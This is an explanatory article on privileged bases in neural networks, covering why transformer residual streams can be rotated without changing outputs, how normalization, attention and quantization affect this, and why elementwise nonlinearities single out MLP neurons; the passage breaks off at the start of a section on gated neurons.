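# Privileged Bases and Whether Individual Neurons Are Natural Units in Neural Networks

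## What is a basis, and what would make one privileged?

A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes for an artificial neural network's internal state that something about the network distinguishes from other possible sets. The term comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to reverse engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can understand. A network's state on a given input is a long list of numbers, but the same state can be written as infinitely many different lists, one for each choice of axes. Anyone who wants to name the parts of a network therefore has to say which axes they are using and why.

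What an explanation of a network describes depends on the choice of basis. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) compare a network's weights to a compiled program and its internal numbers to the program's variables. A line of code makes sense only to a reader who knows what the variables stand for. The choice also matters for global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) describes the theory as one in which specialized processors work in parallel and share a workspace of limited capacity. The 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports such a workspace, but how many specialized processors share it depends on what counts as a processor.

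### The parts of a transformer

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and outputs another, called the layer's activation vector for that input. Most of the arithmetic consists of linear maps, which make each output number a weighted sum of the input numbers. The weights form a grid called a matrix. Two linear maps in a row are equivalent to a single linear map, so a network made entirely of linear maps could compute only weighted sums. Engineers therefore put a nonlinearity between them, usually an elementwise one, which applies the same function to each coordinate separately. ReLU, a common choice, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so (2, −3) becomes (2, 0). GELU is a smoother variant.

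Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it through a linear map and writes to it by adding something. At any depth, it is the vector for the original token plus everything the earlier layers have added. The residual stream has a few hundred coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

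The network repeats one unit, the transformer block, many times over (96 times in GPT-3):

```
residual stream: one vector per token position
   |
   +--> attention heads: read, move information between positions --> add
   |
   +--> MLP layer: linear map, nonlinearity, second linear map --> add
   |
residual stream, on to the next block
```

An attention head moves information between token positions, reading from some and writing to another, and often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its result to the residual stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. Its first linear map produces hidden units, typically four times as many as the stream has coordinates. The nonlinearity then acts on each hidden unit, and the second linear map brings the result back to the stream's width.

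A neuron is one of these hidden units. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, use the word this way and take a neuron's value after the nonlinearity. What happens next is easy to write down. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, put it, a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. For a plain MLP layer, leaving out constant offsets, that gives

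$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \phi(r_i \cdot x)\, w_i$$

where $x$ is the residual-stream vector, $r_i$ holds the weights with which neuron $i$ reads it, $\phi$ is the nonlinearity, and $w_i$ is the fixed vector that the neuron writes. The residual stream has coordinates too, but they are not neurons, because no nonlinearity acts on them one at a time. (Transformers do rescale the vector before each read, a step called layer normalization. Elhage and colleagues fold most of that step into the neighboring weights.)

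### One vector in two coordinate systems

A basis is a set of directions that serve as coordinate axes, chosen so that any vector has exactly one description in terms of them. Take a layer with only two coordinates and the activation vector (3, 4), which means three units along the first axis and four along the second. Now turn both axes by about 53 degrees. In the old coordinates, the new first axis points along (0.6, 0.8) and the new second axis along (−0.8, 0.6). To find how far the vector reaches along a new axis, multiply the matching numbers and add:

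- along the first new axis, 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5
- along the second new axis, −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 0

The vector's coordinates have changed from (3, 4) to (5, 0), but the vector has not moved. A researcher reading the first pair would report two active units, while one reading the second would report only one.

A change of axes like this, which keeps all lengths and angles the same, is a rotation. (Here the word also covers mirror images.) The vector has length 5 in both descriptions. A second vector, (4, 3), becomes (4.8, −1.4), also of length 5. Multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results gives 24 both before and after the rotation. Since the lengths are also unchanged, the angle between the vectors is the same.

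A direction stays the same when the axes change, although its coordinates do not, and networks seem to store a good deal of information in directions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and a feature direction is the direction said to carry it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats an activation vector as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Its example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for individual words, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives "queen". The difference between "man" and "woman" gives a gender direction, which nobody expects to lie along any one axis.

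The choice of axes need not make any difference to the rest of the network either. Suppose the next layer reads the two-coordinate vector with weights 2 and 1. On (3, 4) it gets 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. If the axes turn, the weights have to turn with them, and they become 2 and −1. On (5, 0) the layer then gets 2 × 5 − 1 × 0 = 10. The second vector gives 11 either way, and so on for every vector there is. In general, if a matrix $A$ produces the activation vector and a matrix $B$ reads it, one can pick any invertible matrix $M$, replace $A$ with $MA$ and $B$ with $BM^{-1}$, and get

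$$(BM^{-1})(MA) = BA$$

so the activations are different and the output is identical. A change to the weights that leaves the network's computed function exactly the same is a symmetry. Elhage and colleagues use this one in *Toy Models of Superposition* to explain what it means for a basis not to be privileged.

### Three claims under one word

The term comes from the 2021 *Mathematical Framework*, in which Elhage and colleagues define a privileged basis as one that occurs when some aspect of a model's architecture, such as a ReLU, encourages features to align with the basis dimensions. They list the tokens, the attention patterns (the weights that determine how much each position draws on each other position) and the MLP activations as the places in a transformer where this happens. They do not list the residual stream or the keys, queries and values, which are vectors internal to an attention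 head, and they write that it makes little sense to study individual coordinates of these.

Two years later, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) published *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. The two papers, which share two authors, only seem to contradict each other, because "privileged" had come to cover different claims. It helps to give each claim its own name.

A basis is *architecturally* privileged when the network's equations single out its axes, so that rotating them would change the function the network computes. We can check this from the equations without running the network. The neurons of an MLP layer form such a basis because the layer's nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately.

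A basis is *statistically* privileged when a trained network's activations look different along its axes than along random directions. The 2023 paper tests for this using kurtosis, a measure of how heavy-tailed a set of numbers is. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A Gaussian (the bell curve) has a kurtosis of 3, while a list of ninety-nine zeros and a single one has a kurtosis of about 98. Elhage and colleagues reason that if the axes are arbitrary, each feature points in a random direction relative to them. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like draws from a Gaussian, and sums of Gaussian draws are also Gaussian, so the coordinates of a whole activation vector should have a kurtosis of about 3. In the residual stream of a 200-million-parameter transformer, they found values far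 above that. When they applied a random rotation to the same vectors, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, which is good evidence that the heavy tails were specific to the original axes.

The last claim, the *interpretive* one, is that the axes have meanings people can state. Researchers check it by describing what a neuron responds to and then testing whether the description predicts when the neuron will fire. A polysemantic neuron, which responds to several apparently unrelated things, counts against the claim.

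The 2021 definition combines the architectural and interpretive claims by describing an architecture that encourages features to align with the axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022), from the same group, separates them. It says that an activation function "breaks the symmetry" between directions, that features often fail to align with the resulting axes, and that a privileged basis is only a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable.

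In fact each of the three claims can be true while the other two are false.

The architectural claim already holds for an MLP layer before training, when every weight is drawn at random from one Gaussian, because the nonlinearity singles out the neurons in the equations. But the weighted sums entering the nonlinearity are equally likely to point in any direction, and the neurons have not learned anything to describe. A ReLU does leave a visible pattern along the axes, even without training, because it sets about half of the values to zero. Training may or may not change how activations are arranged relative to the axes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), which proposes a way to measure this alignment, allows that activations may cluster along the privileged axes, cluster away from them, or bear no relation to them, and it cites earlier studies that disagree on this.

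A well-known example of an architectural axis without a clear meaning is a neuron in an image model that responded to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues grant that a cat's paw and the front of a car might have some deep commonality, but they think it simpler to suppose that the network grouped unrelated features. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. According to Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reports of neurons that fire on many unrelated inputs were one of the main reasons researchers moved from neurons to other units. Researchers now disagree about how common such neurons are. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its standard examples and that most neurons have one main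 job. The dispute is only about the interpretive claim, since both sides accept that the nonlinearity singles out the neurons.

The residual stream is an example of a statistical pattern by itself. Its equations treat all directions alike, or very nearly, yet some of its coordinates take extreme values. Elhage and colleagues raise the question of what those coordinates represent, but set it aside to ask why the extreme values fall along the axes at all. Researchers can establish that an axis is statistically unusual without knowing what it means.

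Directions can have meaning without the other two properties, as in this invented example. A network stores the pitch and loudness of a sound along two perpendicular directions in a vector. Across inputs, the two quantities vary independently, and each follows a bell curve of the same width. Both axes have clear meanings, but only linear maps act on the vector, so the equations do not single them out. The activations do not reveal them either, because they form a round cloud when plotted, and no statistic of that cloud can recover the axes. This is an extreme version of a caveat in the 2023 paper that a kurtosis above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out, since the features might be Gaussian. According to the paper, this is probably uncommon, because many features are likely to be sparse, meaning absent from most inputs.

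Real networks could have a milder version of the same problem. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features can be exactly perpendicular to one another without lining up with the neurons. Every neuron would then respond to a mixture of features. A readable set of axes would still exist, but the nonlinearity would act on a different set.

### The invariance test

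One way to test whether a proposed unit is a real part of a network is to apply a symmetry, a change in how we describe the network that doesn't change what it computes. If the unit disappears, it is suspect.

In the two-coordinate layer, the second unit had zero activation on the input in one description but not in the other, although the output was 10 in both. Whether that unit was zero therefore depended on the choice of axes. The rotation did not change the vector's length or its angle to other vectors.

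Something similar happens to the extreme coordinates of the residual stream. If we rotate the stream at random and adjust the weights to match, a value that was on one coordinate spreads over all $d$ of them, with roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size on each. In the 2023 model $d$ was 1,280, so each coordinate would get about one thirty-sixth of the value. The direction that carried the large value still exists, but it no longer lines up with a coordinate, so it no longer gives us any reason to count coordinates as parts. The gender direction, which is the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman", also rotates along with the word vectors, but it was never a coordinate, so the rotation doesn't change its status.

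Renumbering neurons is a fair test because it leaves the network's computation unchanged, as long as each neuron keeps its weights, whereas an arbitrary rotation would change it. Renumbering shows that "neuron 17" is only a label, but the neuron is easy to find again under its new number.

The test also helps with newer uses of "privileged" that do not concern a basis. Guda (2026) starts from the vector that a model uses to score the token it is about to predict, removes that direction from the residual stream, and sorts the remaining directions by how much they vary across prompts. The prediction direction lies about 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation. Scrambling the most variable group of directions, at roughly 70% of the network's depth, changed the first generated token in 64% of cases. Guda calls this ordering privileged, proposes statistical distinctness as the minimum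 requirement for the term, and cites the effect on behavior as further support. The ordering has no fixed axes, since the reference direction changes with each prediction. It survives rotation because the scoring vectors rotate with everything else. It would not survive stretching the space, which changes angles, and whether stretching counts as a harmless change depends on details such as layer normalization, which uses the vector's length.

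However, a direction picked at random also passes this test, because it turns with the axes, and it need not mean or do anything. The test can therefore cast doubt on a candidate but cannot establish one. One may also question whether producing the same output is the right standard for calling two descriptions equivalent.

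## Why can the residual stream be rotated without changing what a transformer computes?

Each layer of a transformer multiplies the residual stream by one matrix at the start and multiplies its result by another at the end, so no layer acts on the stream's coordinates one at a time. If we rotate the stream, we can always change the first matrix to undo the rotation and the second to apply it to the layer's output. The layer's nonlinearity then receives the same numbers as before.

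### The derivation

Let $h$ be the residual-stream vector at one token position, and leave normalization aside for the moment. An MLP layer computes

$$F(h) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h)$$

which is the earlier sum over neurons in matrix form. The rows of $W_{\text{in}}$ are the neurons' reading weights, the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ are the vectors they write, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity. Attention fits the same form, except that its $\sigma$ combines vectors from several positions.

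Now choose a rotation matrix $R$. Its inverse is its transpose, so $R^\top R$ is the identity matrix. Change the weights as follows:

1. Replace every matrix that writes to the stream, such as $W_{\text{out}}$, with $RW_{\text{out}}$. This includes the embedding matrix, which supplies each token's initial vector.
2. Replace every matrix that reads from the stream, such as $W_{\text{in}}$, with $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$. This includes the unembedding matrix, which turns the final stream vector into a score for each possible next token.

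The stream now starts out as $Rh$ instead of $h$, and the first layer reads

$$(W_{\text{in}}R^\top)(Rh) = W_{\text{in}}h$$

which is what it read before. It therefore writes $RF(h)$, and the stream becomes

$$Rh + RF(h) = R\,(h + F(h))$$

The result is the old stream rotated by $R$, so the same argument applies to the next layer. At the end, the unembedding matrix undoes the rotation, and every token gets the same score as before. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) give this derivation in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*. They point out that $R$ does not have to commute with the nonlinearity, because it cancels before the nonlinearity and is reapplied after it.

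For example, suppose the residual stream is $h = (3, 4)$ and a readout has weights $(1, 2)$. The readout gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. A quarter turn sends $(a, b)$ to $(-b, a)$, so the stream becomes $(-4, 3)$ and the weights become $(-2, 1)$. The readout still gives (−2) × (−4) + 1 × 3 = 11. Rotating only the stream would give 1 × (−4) + 2 × 3 = 2.

Suppose this readout belongs to a ReLU neuron that writes along $(1, -1)$. The ReLU leaves 11 unchanged, and the neuron moves the stream from $(3, 4)$ to $(14, -7)$. In the rotated network, the same neuron writes along $(1, 1)$ and moves the stream from $(-4, 3)$ to $(7, 14)$, which is $(14, -7)$ after a quarter turn.

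All the layers add to one running vector, so they have to share one $R$. But a rotation of a $d$-dimensional space still has $d(d-1)/2$ adjustable numbers, or 818,560 for a stream with 1,280 coordinates. Every such transformer therefore belongs to a continuous family of networks that have different weights but give identical outputs, and "coordinate 5 of the stream" refers to a different direction in almost every one of them.

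Without normalization, $R$ could be any invertible matrix, as with the two linear maps $A$ and $B$ earlier. For example, stretching the first axis tenfold changes $h$ to $(30, 4)$, and dividing the matching weight by ten changes the weight vector to $(0.1, 2)$. The readout is still 3 + 8 = 11.

### What normalization changes

Real transformers normalize the stream before each read. One common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale.

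The division does not interfere with a rotation, because a rotation leaves the vector's length alone. Up to a constant factor, RMSNorm without scales turns $(3, 4)$ into $(0.6, 0.8)$, and it turns $(-4, 3)$ into $(-0.8, 0.6)$, which is the same vector after a quarter turn. The readout is 2.2 in both networks. The tenfold stretch no longer works, however. The vector $(30, 4)$ has a length of about 30.3, so the readout drops to about 0.36. Normalization therefore cuts the freedom down from all invertible matrices to rotations. (One can also multiply everything written to the stream by a single positive number, since the division removes it again, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.)

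RMSNorm's learned scales act on each coordinate separately, but they don't prevent rotation because we can absorb them into the matrix that follows. Suppose RMSNorm gives $(0.6, 0.8)$ before scaling, and the scales are 2 and 1. The scaled output is $(1.2, 0.8)$, and the readout $(1, 2)$ gives 2.8. If we move the scales into the readout, it becomes $(2, 2)$, and applying it to the unscaled $(0.6, 0.8)$ still gives 2.8. We can then rotate the new readout like any other.

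LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the coordinates from each coordinate before dividing, which removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) describes the normalized vectors as lying on a sphere in the plane perpendicular to the all-ones vector. A rotation that moved the all-ones direction would change which part of the stream LayerNorm removes.

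*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) moves LayerNorm's subtraction of the average into the embedding matrix and every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Everything added to the stream then averages zero, so the stream does too, and LayerNorm has nothing left to subtract. The outputs stay the same because the layers only ever read the vector after the subtraction. LayerNorm is thus reduced to RMSNorm, and the rotation argument applies. Even without this conversion, LayerNorm singles out only one direction, not a whole set of axes, and no layer can read that direction.

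*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) ranks the components of a transformer by which coordinate changes they allow without changing what the model computes. Linear layers allow any invertible linear transformation, and RMSNorm allows rotations. GELU allows only a reordering of the coordinates, so the rotation argument doesn't apply to the neurons.

### The same freedom inside attention heads

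An attention head has a similar freedom of its own. To decide how much position $m$ should draw on position $n$, the head computes a query vector $W_Q h_m$ and a key vector $W_K h_n$, multiplies them coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the results. Only this score affects anything later. For any invertible matrix $\Lambda$, we can therefore apply $\Lambda$ to the queries and its inverse transpose to the keys:

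$$(\Lambda W_Q h_m)\cdot(\Lambda^{-\top} W_K h_n) = (W_Q h_m)\cdot(W_K h_n)$$

The head's value vectors can be transformed in the same way. The head takes a weighted average of value vectors $W_V h_n$ and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$. Averaging is linear, so replacing $W_V$ with $\Lambda W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O\Lambda^{-1}$ leaves the head's output unchanged.

No normalization comes between the two matrices here, so coordinates can be stretched without changing the computation, and angles are no longer meaningful. For example, the query $(1, 2)$ and the key $(3, 1)$ have a score of 5 and are 45 degrees apart. Doubling the query's first coordinate and halving the key's gives $(2, 2)$ and $(1.5, 1)$, whose score is still 5 but whose angle is about 11 degrees. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) applies this point to KeyDiff, a method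 that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the angles between them. Two sets of weights that compute the same function could lead KeyDiff to discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that KeyDiff works, but they do dispute that those angles can explain the model's computation.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that, for all but a negligible set of weights, the only symmetries of a basic attention layer are these matrix changes and reorderings of the heads. Blending two heads into a new pair would therefore generally change what the layer computes. So an individual head passes the invariance test for a natural unit, unlike a coordinate of the residual stream.

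Rotary position encoding, which many current models use, removes most of the query-key freedom. It groups a head's coordinates into fixed pairs, each spanning a plane, and rotates every query and key within each plane by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each plane. The score now includes a rotation $\Theta$ between the query and the key that depends on the distance between the tokens, and $\Lambda$ cancels only if it commutes with $\Theta$ at every distance. Tran and colleagues prove that this leaves just one rotation and one rescaling per plane. For a head with 64 dimensions, the number of adjustable quantities falls from 4,096 to 64.

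In these models, queries and keys have a privileged set of planes, but no privileged axes within each plane. This qualifies the 2021 framework's claim that queries and keys have no privileged basis. The angles between queries and keys still depend on the choice of weights, because each plane can have its own scale.

Rotary encoding does not change the values. *GaugeQuant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) adds that when several query heads share the same keys and values, they must also share one rotation of the values. Bento and Seabra learned such rotations for two models, along with rotations of the MLP activations that the model applies as it runs. At 16-bit precision, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) was the same with and without the rotations, at 9.56 for Qwen-2.5 0.5B and 4.08 for LLaMA-2 7B. They measured it on a single window of 2,048 tokens, a small sample but large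 enough to reveal a broken symmetry.

### Rotating real models

Computers round numbers, so a symmetry that is exact on paper could fail in practice. Elhage and colleagues checked this in 2023 on a version of their 200-million-parameter model that used RMSNorm with a single scale for all coordinates. They multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The model's test loss was about 3.02 nats, and the rotation changed it far less than training from a different random seed did.

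Ashkboos and colleagues have since used this symmetry in SliceGPT to shrink much larger models. Their method rotates the stream so that its axes line up with the directions along which activations vary most. It then deletes the axes with the least variation, together with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. The rotation doesn't change the model's output, so any loss in accuracy comes from the deletion. At a slicing level of 25%, LLaMA-2 70B kept 96% of its accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks without retraining. They first planned to compare this with simply deleting the rows or columns with the smallest norms, but perplexity rose into the thousands after only a few deletions.

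SliceGPT also relaxes the requirement that all layers share one rotation. The directions of greatest variation differ from layer to layer, so it uses a different rotation for each layer and inserts a matrix between layers to correct for the change.

Two other methods from 2024 use rotations for quantization, or storing numbers with fewer bits. A few very large coordinates make this difficult, because the rounding grid has to stretch to include them and everything else gets rounded coarsely. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) spreads the large values out with a randomized Hadamard matrix, a rotation whose entries differ only in sign. Rotating the LLaMA-2 models and rounding all weights, activations and stored keys and values to 8 bits raised perplexity from 5.47 to 5.50 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 3.32 to 3.33 for the 70-billion-parameter one. These small increases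 include the effect of the rounding, so the rotation itself can have had very little effect.

*SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested 100 randomly rotated versions of LLaMA-2 7B, all equivalent at full precision, after rounding their weights and activations to 4 bits. Average accuracy on reasoning tasks differed by up to 13 points between the best and worst versions. Training the rotation gave even better results.

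The result fits the theory because rounding is an elementwise nonlinearity and, as Bento and Seabra note, does not commute with rotations. If we count the rounding of activations as part of the network's equations, a quantized transformer has an architecturally privileged basis in its residual stream, while the same model at full precision has none.

### Models trained from different starting points

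In all of these cases, researchers rotated a trained model on purpose. If the equations do not favor any axes, two models trained from different random weights might well also end up with differently oriented streams.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with 512 stream coordinates, each trained from a different random seed. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on the first model's stream. This second network learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. McCann then applied it to the other models and measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the mean. Next, for each pair of models at each point in the network, McCann found the single rotation that brought the two sets of activations closest together (a Procrustes fit) and repeated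 the test. McCann also ran the test on a transformer with 104,000 parameters that learned to match brackets.

| | Pythia-70m | Bracket-matching model |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance before rotation | −2.11 to 0.75 | −1.53 to −0.58 |
| Explained variance after rotation | 0.85 to 0.99 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
| Distance of the fitted rotation from "no rotation" | 31.99 on average | 10.80 to 11.25 |
| Distance expected for a random rotation | 32.00 | 11.31 |

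The second column covers five copies that shared no weights. The distance in the last two rows is $\lVert R - I\rVert$, the square root of the summed squared differences between the entries of the rotation matrix and the identity matrix. For a random rotation in $d$ dimensions, this distance is close to $\sqrt{2d}$.

This distance alone doesn't show that the rotations are random, because shuffling the coordinates so that none keeps its place also gives exactly $\sqrt{2d}$. McCann ruled out such shuffles by finding the closest shuffle to each fitted rotation, which was only about 7% closer than the identity, as expected by chance. The rotations' eigenvalues also matched those of random rotations. But the eigenvalues determine the distance, so those two tests overlap, and neither shows which directions are rotated into which. The results support calling the rotations "near-random", but not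 McCann's stronger claim that they are uniform random draws.

The recovery in explained variance is also a lenient test. On the bracket-matching models, McCann fed the autoencoder random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and it still scored 0.94 to 0.98. A high score after rotation therefore shows that the two models' activations have matching overall distributions, but not necessarily that the models represent the same features. A stricter test is whether each dictionary entry becomes active on the same inputs in both models. For Pythia-70m, the average correlation rose from 0.01–0.08 before rotation to 0.25–0.44 after it, still far from a full match.

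One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the rest. When each model had its own autoencoder, the best matches between the dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 without any rotation (1 means identical directions, 0 means perpendicular ones). If the streams really differ by a near-random rotation, the dictionaries should too, and with about 4,000 entries in 512 dimensions, the best matches should be below 0.2. McCann's explanation is that the half of the autoencoder that writes the reconstruction agrees across models while the half that reads activations does not, but a rotation of the stream should rotate both. Another possible explanation is that the autoencoders began training from the same random dictionary.

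The models also differ by more than a rotation. McCann searched for rotations, reorderings and rescalings that would line up the weights of the bracket-matching models, using copies that shared their input and output weights to make the task easier. The worst-matching weight matrix still had a mean squared error of 0.26 to 0.30, far above the limit of 0.001 that McCann had set in advance. The experiments suggest that separately trained small models orient their streams very differently and that one rotation removes much of the difference. McCann has not tested models with billions of parameters.

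### Directions that turn with the stream

A stream without privileged axes can still have special directions, such as a token's readout vector, which is its row of the unembedding matrix with any normalization scales folded in. Rotating the stream rotates all the readout vectors together, so the angle between those for "cat" and "dog" doesn't change. Neurons' input and output weight vectors rotate in the same way. The weights determine all of these directions, so we can still find them after any rotation.

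The angles between directions are preserved only because normalization limits us to rotations. Yao and colleagues show that if a matrix $A$ changes the stream, a direction $v$ that a layer writes becomes $Av$, while a readout $w$ becomes $A^{-\top}w$. For a rotation, $A^{-\top}$ equals $A$, so both turn together. Other matrices can change the angle between them. For example, the writing direction $(1, 1)$ and the readout $(1, 2)$ are about 18 degrees apart. Stretching the first coordinate tenfold turns them into $(10, 1)$ and $(0.1, 2)$, which are about 81 degrees apart, but their dot product is still 3. How strongly one layer's output drives another layer's readout is therefore safer to measure than the angle between them, because it does not depend on which changes we count as harmless.

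Training produces one set of weights, so its coordinates are a fact about the model we actually have, even if other weights would compute the same function. Yao and colleagues accept this, but argue that it is a fact about the weights and the training run, not the function, and that anyone generalizing from it must show that it holds across runs. The derivation doesn't rule out a pattern along the stored axes, and in practice training often leaves one.

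SliceGPT keeps the directions with the most variation, but Thrash and colleagues found that equally large errors along different directions can have quite different effects on a model's predictions. They chose which directions to delete by combining variation with an estimate of how sensitive the output is to each direction. On Llama 3.2 3B at a pruning level of 30%, this reduced the divergence between the pruned and original models' predictions from 1.58 to 0.94. Both variation and sensitivity rotate with the stream, so one can rank directions by importance without using the original coordinates.

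## Why do elementwise nonlinearities single out the neurons?

We can rotate the residual stream without changing the network's output because the weights that read from the stream can undo the rotation before any nonlinearity is applied. A rotation of an MLP layer's hidden units would have to be undone after the nonlinearity, which generally doesn't work because elementwise nonlinearities don't commute with most rotations.

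Suppose two hidden units receive the weighted sums (1, −1). ReLU turns these into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged because neither number is negative. Rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

No other matrix in the next layer can make up for the rotation, because it would have to restore the right output for every input, and three inputs are enough to rule that out. Restoring the right outputs for the inputs (1, −1) and (0, 1) determines all four of the matrix's entries. With those entries, the input (1, 0) gives (0.5, 1), but the original layer gives (1, 0).

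We can still rotate the neurons' values after the nonlinearity, since the layer's second matrix is linear and can undo the rotation. But no earlier matrix can absorb that rotation, so the model has to perform it as an extra step, as in Bento and Seabra's experiment, and the neurons are still there just before that step. Their axes no longer matter once the second matrix has written the result to the residual stream, which is why *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does not count the layer's outputs as a privileged basis.

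### Which changes pass through

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, work out which linear changes a given nonlinearity lets through. An invertible matrix $A$ qualifies if there is another matrix $B$ such that

$$\sigma(Ax) = B\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

Each such $A$ gives a symmetry of the network. We multiply the layer's incoming weights (and constant offsets) by $A$ and adjust the next matrix to undo $B$. Most of the entries below come from their paper. The entry for tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, comes from Bird's *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025).

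| Nonlinearity | Linear changes that pass through it |
|---|---|
| None (a purely linear layer) | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU | Reordering, and multiplying each coordinate by a positive number |
| tanh | Reordering, and flipping signs |
| GELU, sigmoid | Reordering only |
| A power such as $x^2$ | Reordering, and multiplying each coordinate by any nonzero number |

The proof for ReLU is short. ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and slope 0 for negative ones. Write $s(z)$ for that slope, and suppose that $\text{ReLU}(Ax) = B\,\text{ReLU}(x)$ for every $x$. Differentiating the $i$-th output with respect to $x_j$ gives

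$$s\Big(\sum_k a_{ik}x_k\Big)\,a_{ij} = b_{ij}\,s(x_j)$$

1. Since $A$ is invertible, row $i$ has some nonzero entry $a_{ij}$. Hold $x_j$ at a positive value, so that the right side stays at $b_{ij}$.
2. If row $i$ had a second nonzero entry $a_{ik}$, we could vary $x_k$ until the weighted sum changed sign. The left side would jump between $a_{ij}$ and 0 while the right side stayed put, which is impossible. Each row therefore has exactly one nonzero entry.
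3. These entries must lie in different columns, or $A$ would not be invertible. So $A$ can only reorder the coordinates and rescale them.
4. The scales must be positive. If $a$ were negative, setting $x = -1$ in $\text{ReLU}(ax) = b\,\text{ReLU}(x)$ would give a positive number on the left and zero on the right.

Godfrey and colleagues prove the first three steps for every nonlinearity that is neither constant nor linear and has a slope at all but finitely many points. Only the last step depends on the function. Sign flips pass through tanh, because flipping the input's sign flips the output's sign. Stretching does not, because tanh(2x) levels off at the same height as tanh(x) but is twice as steep at zero.

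For GELU, even a positive stretch gives different results before and after the nonlinearity, but the difference is fairly small because GELU resembles ReLU for large inputs. For inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian, Godfrey and colleagues estimate that a large stretch produces an error of about 0.13 times the stretch factor, or roughly a fifth of the output's typical size.

For ReLU, we can also recover the neurons' axes from the symmetries. Godfrey and colleagues prove that if these symmetries only permute a finite set of directions, every direction in the set must lie along a neuron's axis, either positive or negative. Rescaling the neurons one at a time would turn any other direction into infinitely many new ones.

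GELU's smaller group doesn't determine the axes by itself. With three neurons, reordering the coordinates also just reorders the perpendicular directions (1, −2, −2), (−2, 1, −2) and (−2, −2, 1). We can rule these directions out because GELU does not act on them separately. If we switched to coordinates along them, applied GELU to each coordinate and switched back, we would get a different function.

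If we double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, its activation doubles but the network's output stays the same. Comparing how active two ReLU neurons are therefore makes sense only if we also take account of the vectors they write.

### Testing the symmetries on trained networks

Godfrey and colleagues tested the theory on a small image classifier with about 87% accuracy. They transformed the weights feeding one of its ReLU layers, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the data) to see how much accuracy they could recover. The later layers recovered far more accuracy after a random reordering with positive rescaling than after a random rotation. The later weights can be set to restore the original function exactly after reordering and rescaling, but the next matrix cannot undo a rotation.

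They also joined the early layers of one classifier to the later layers of another trained from a different random seed, using 32 pairs of classifiers with about 91% accuracy. When an unrestricted linear map connected the two parts, the combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals. When the map could only reorder and positively rescale the channels (a channel is one neuron applied at every position in the image), the loss in accuracy stayed below 10% at all but one layer. Matching neurons one to one therefore accounts for much of the difference between two trained networks, but the remaining gap means that one network's neurons are not just a reordered and rescaled copy of the other's.

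### Gated neurons

Many current language models use a different kind of neuron, including Llama 3.1 and the Qwen3.6 model that Tigges and colleagues study. In these models each neuron reads the residual stream twice, with "gate" weights $g_i$ and "up" weights $u_i$, and multiplies the two results after passing the first through a nonlinearity. The name for this design is SwiGLU. Without constant offsets, the layer computes

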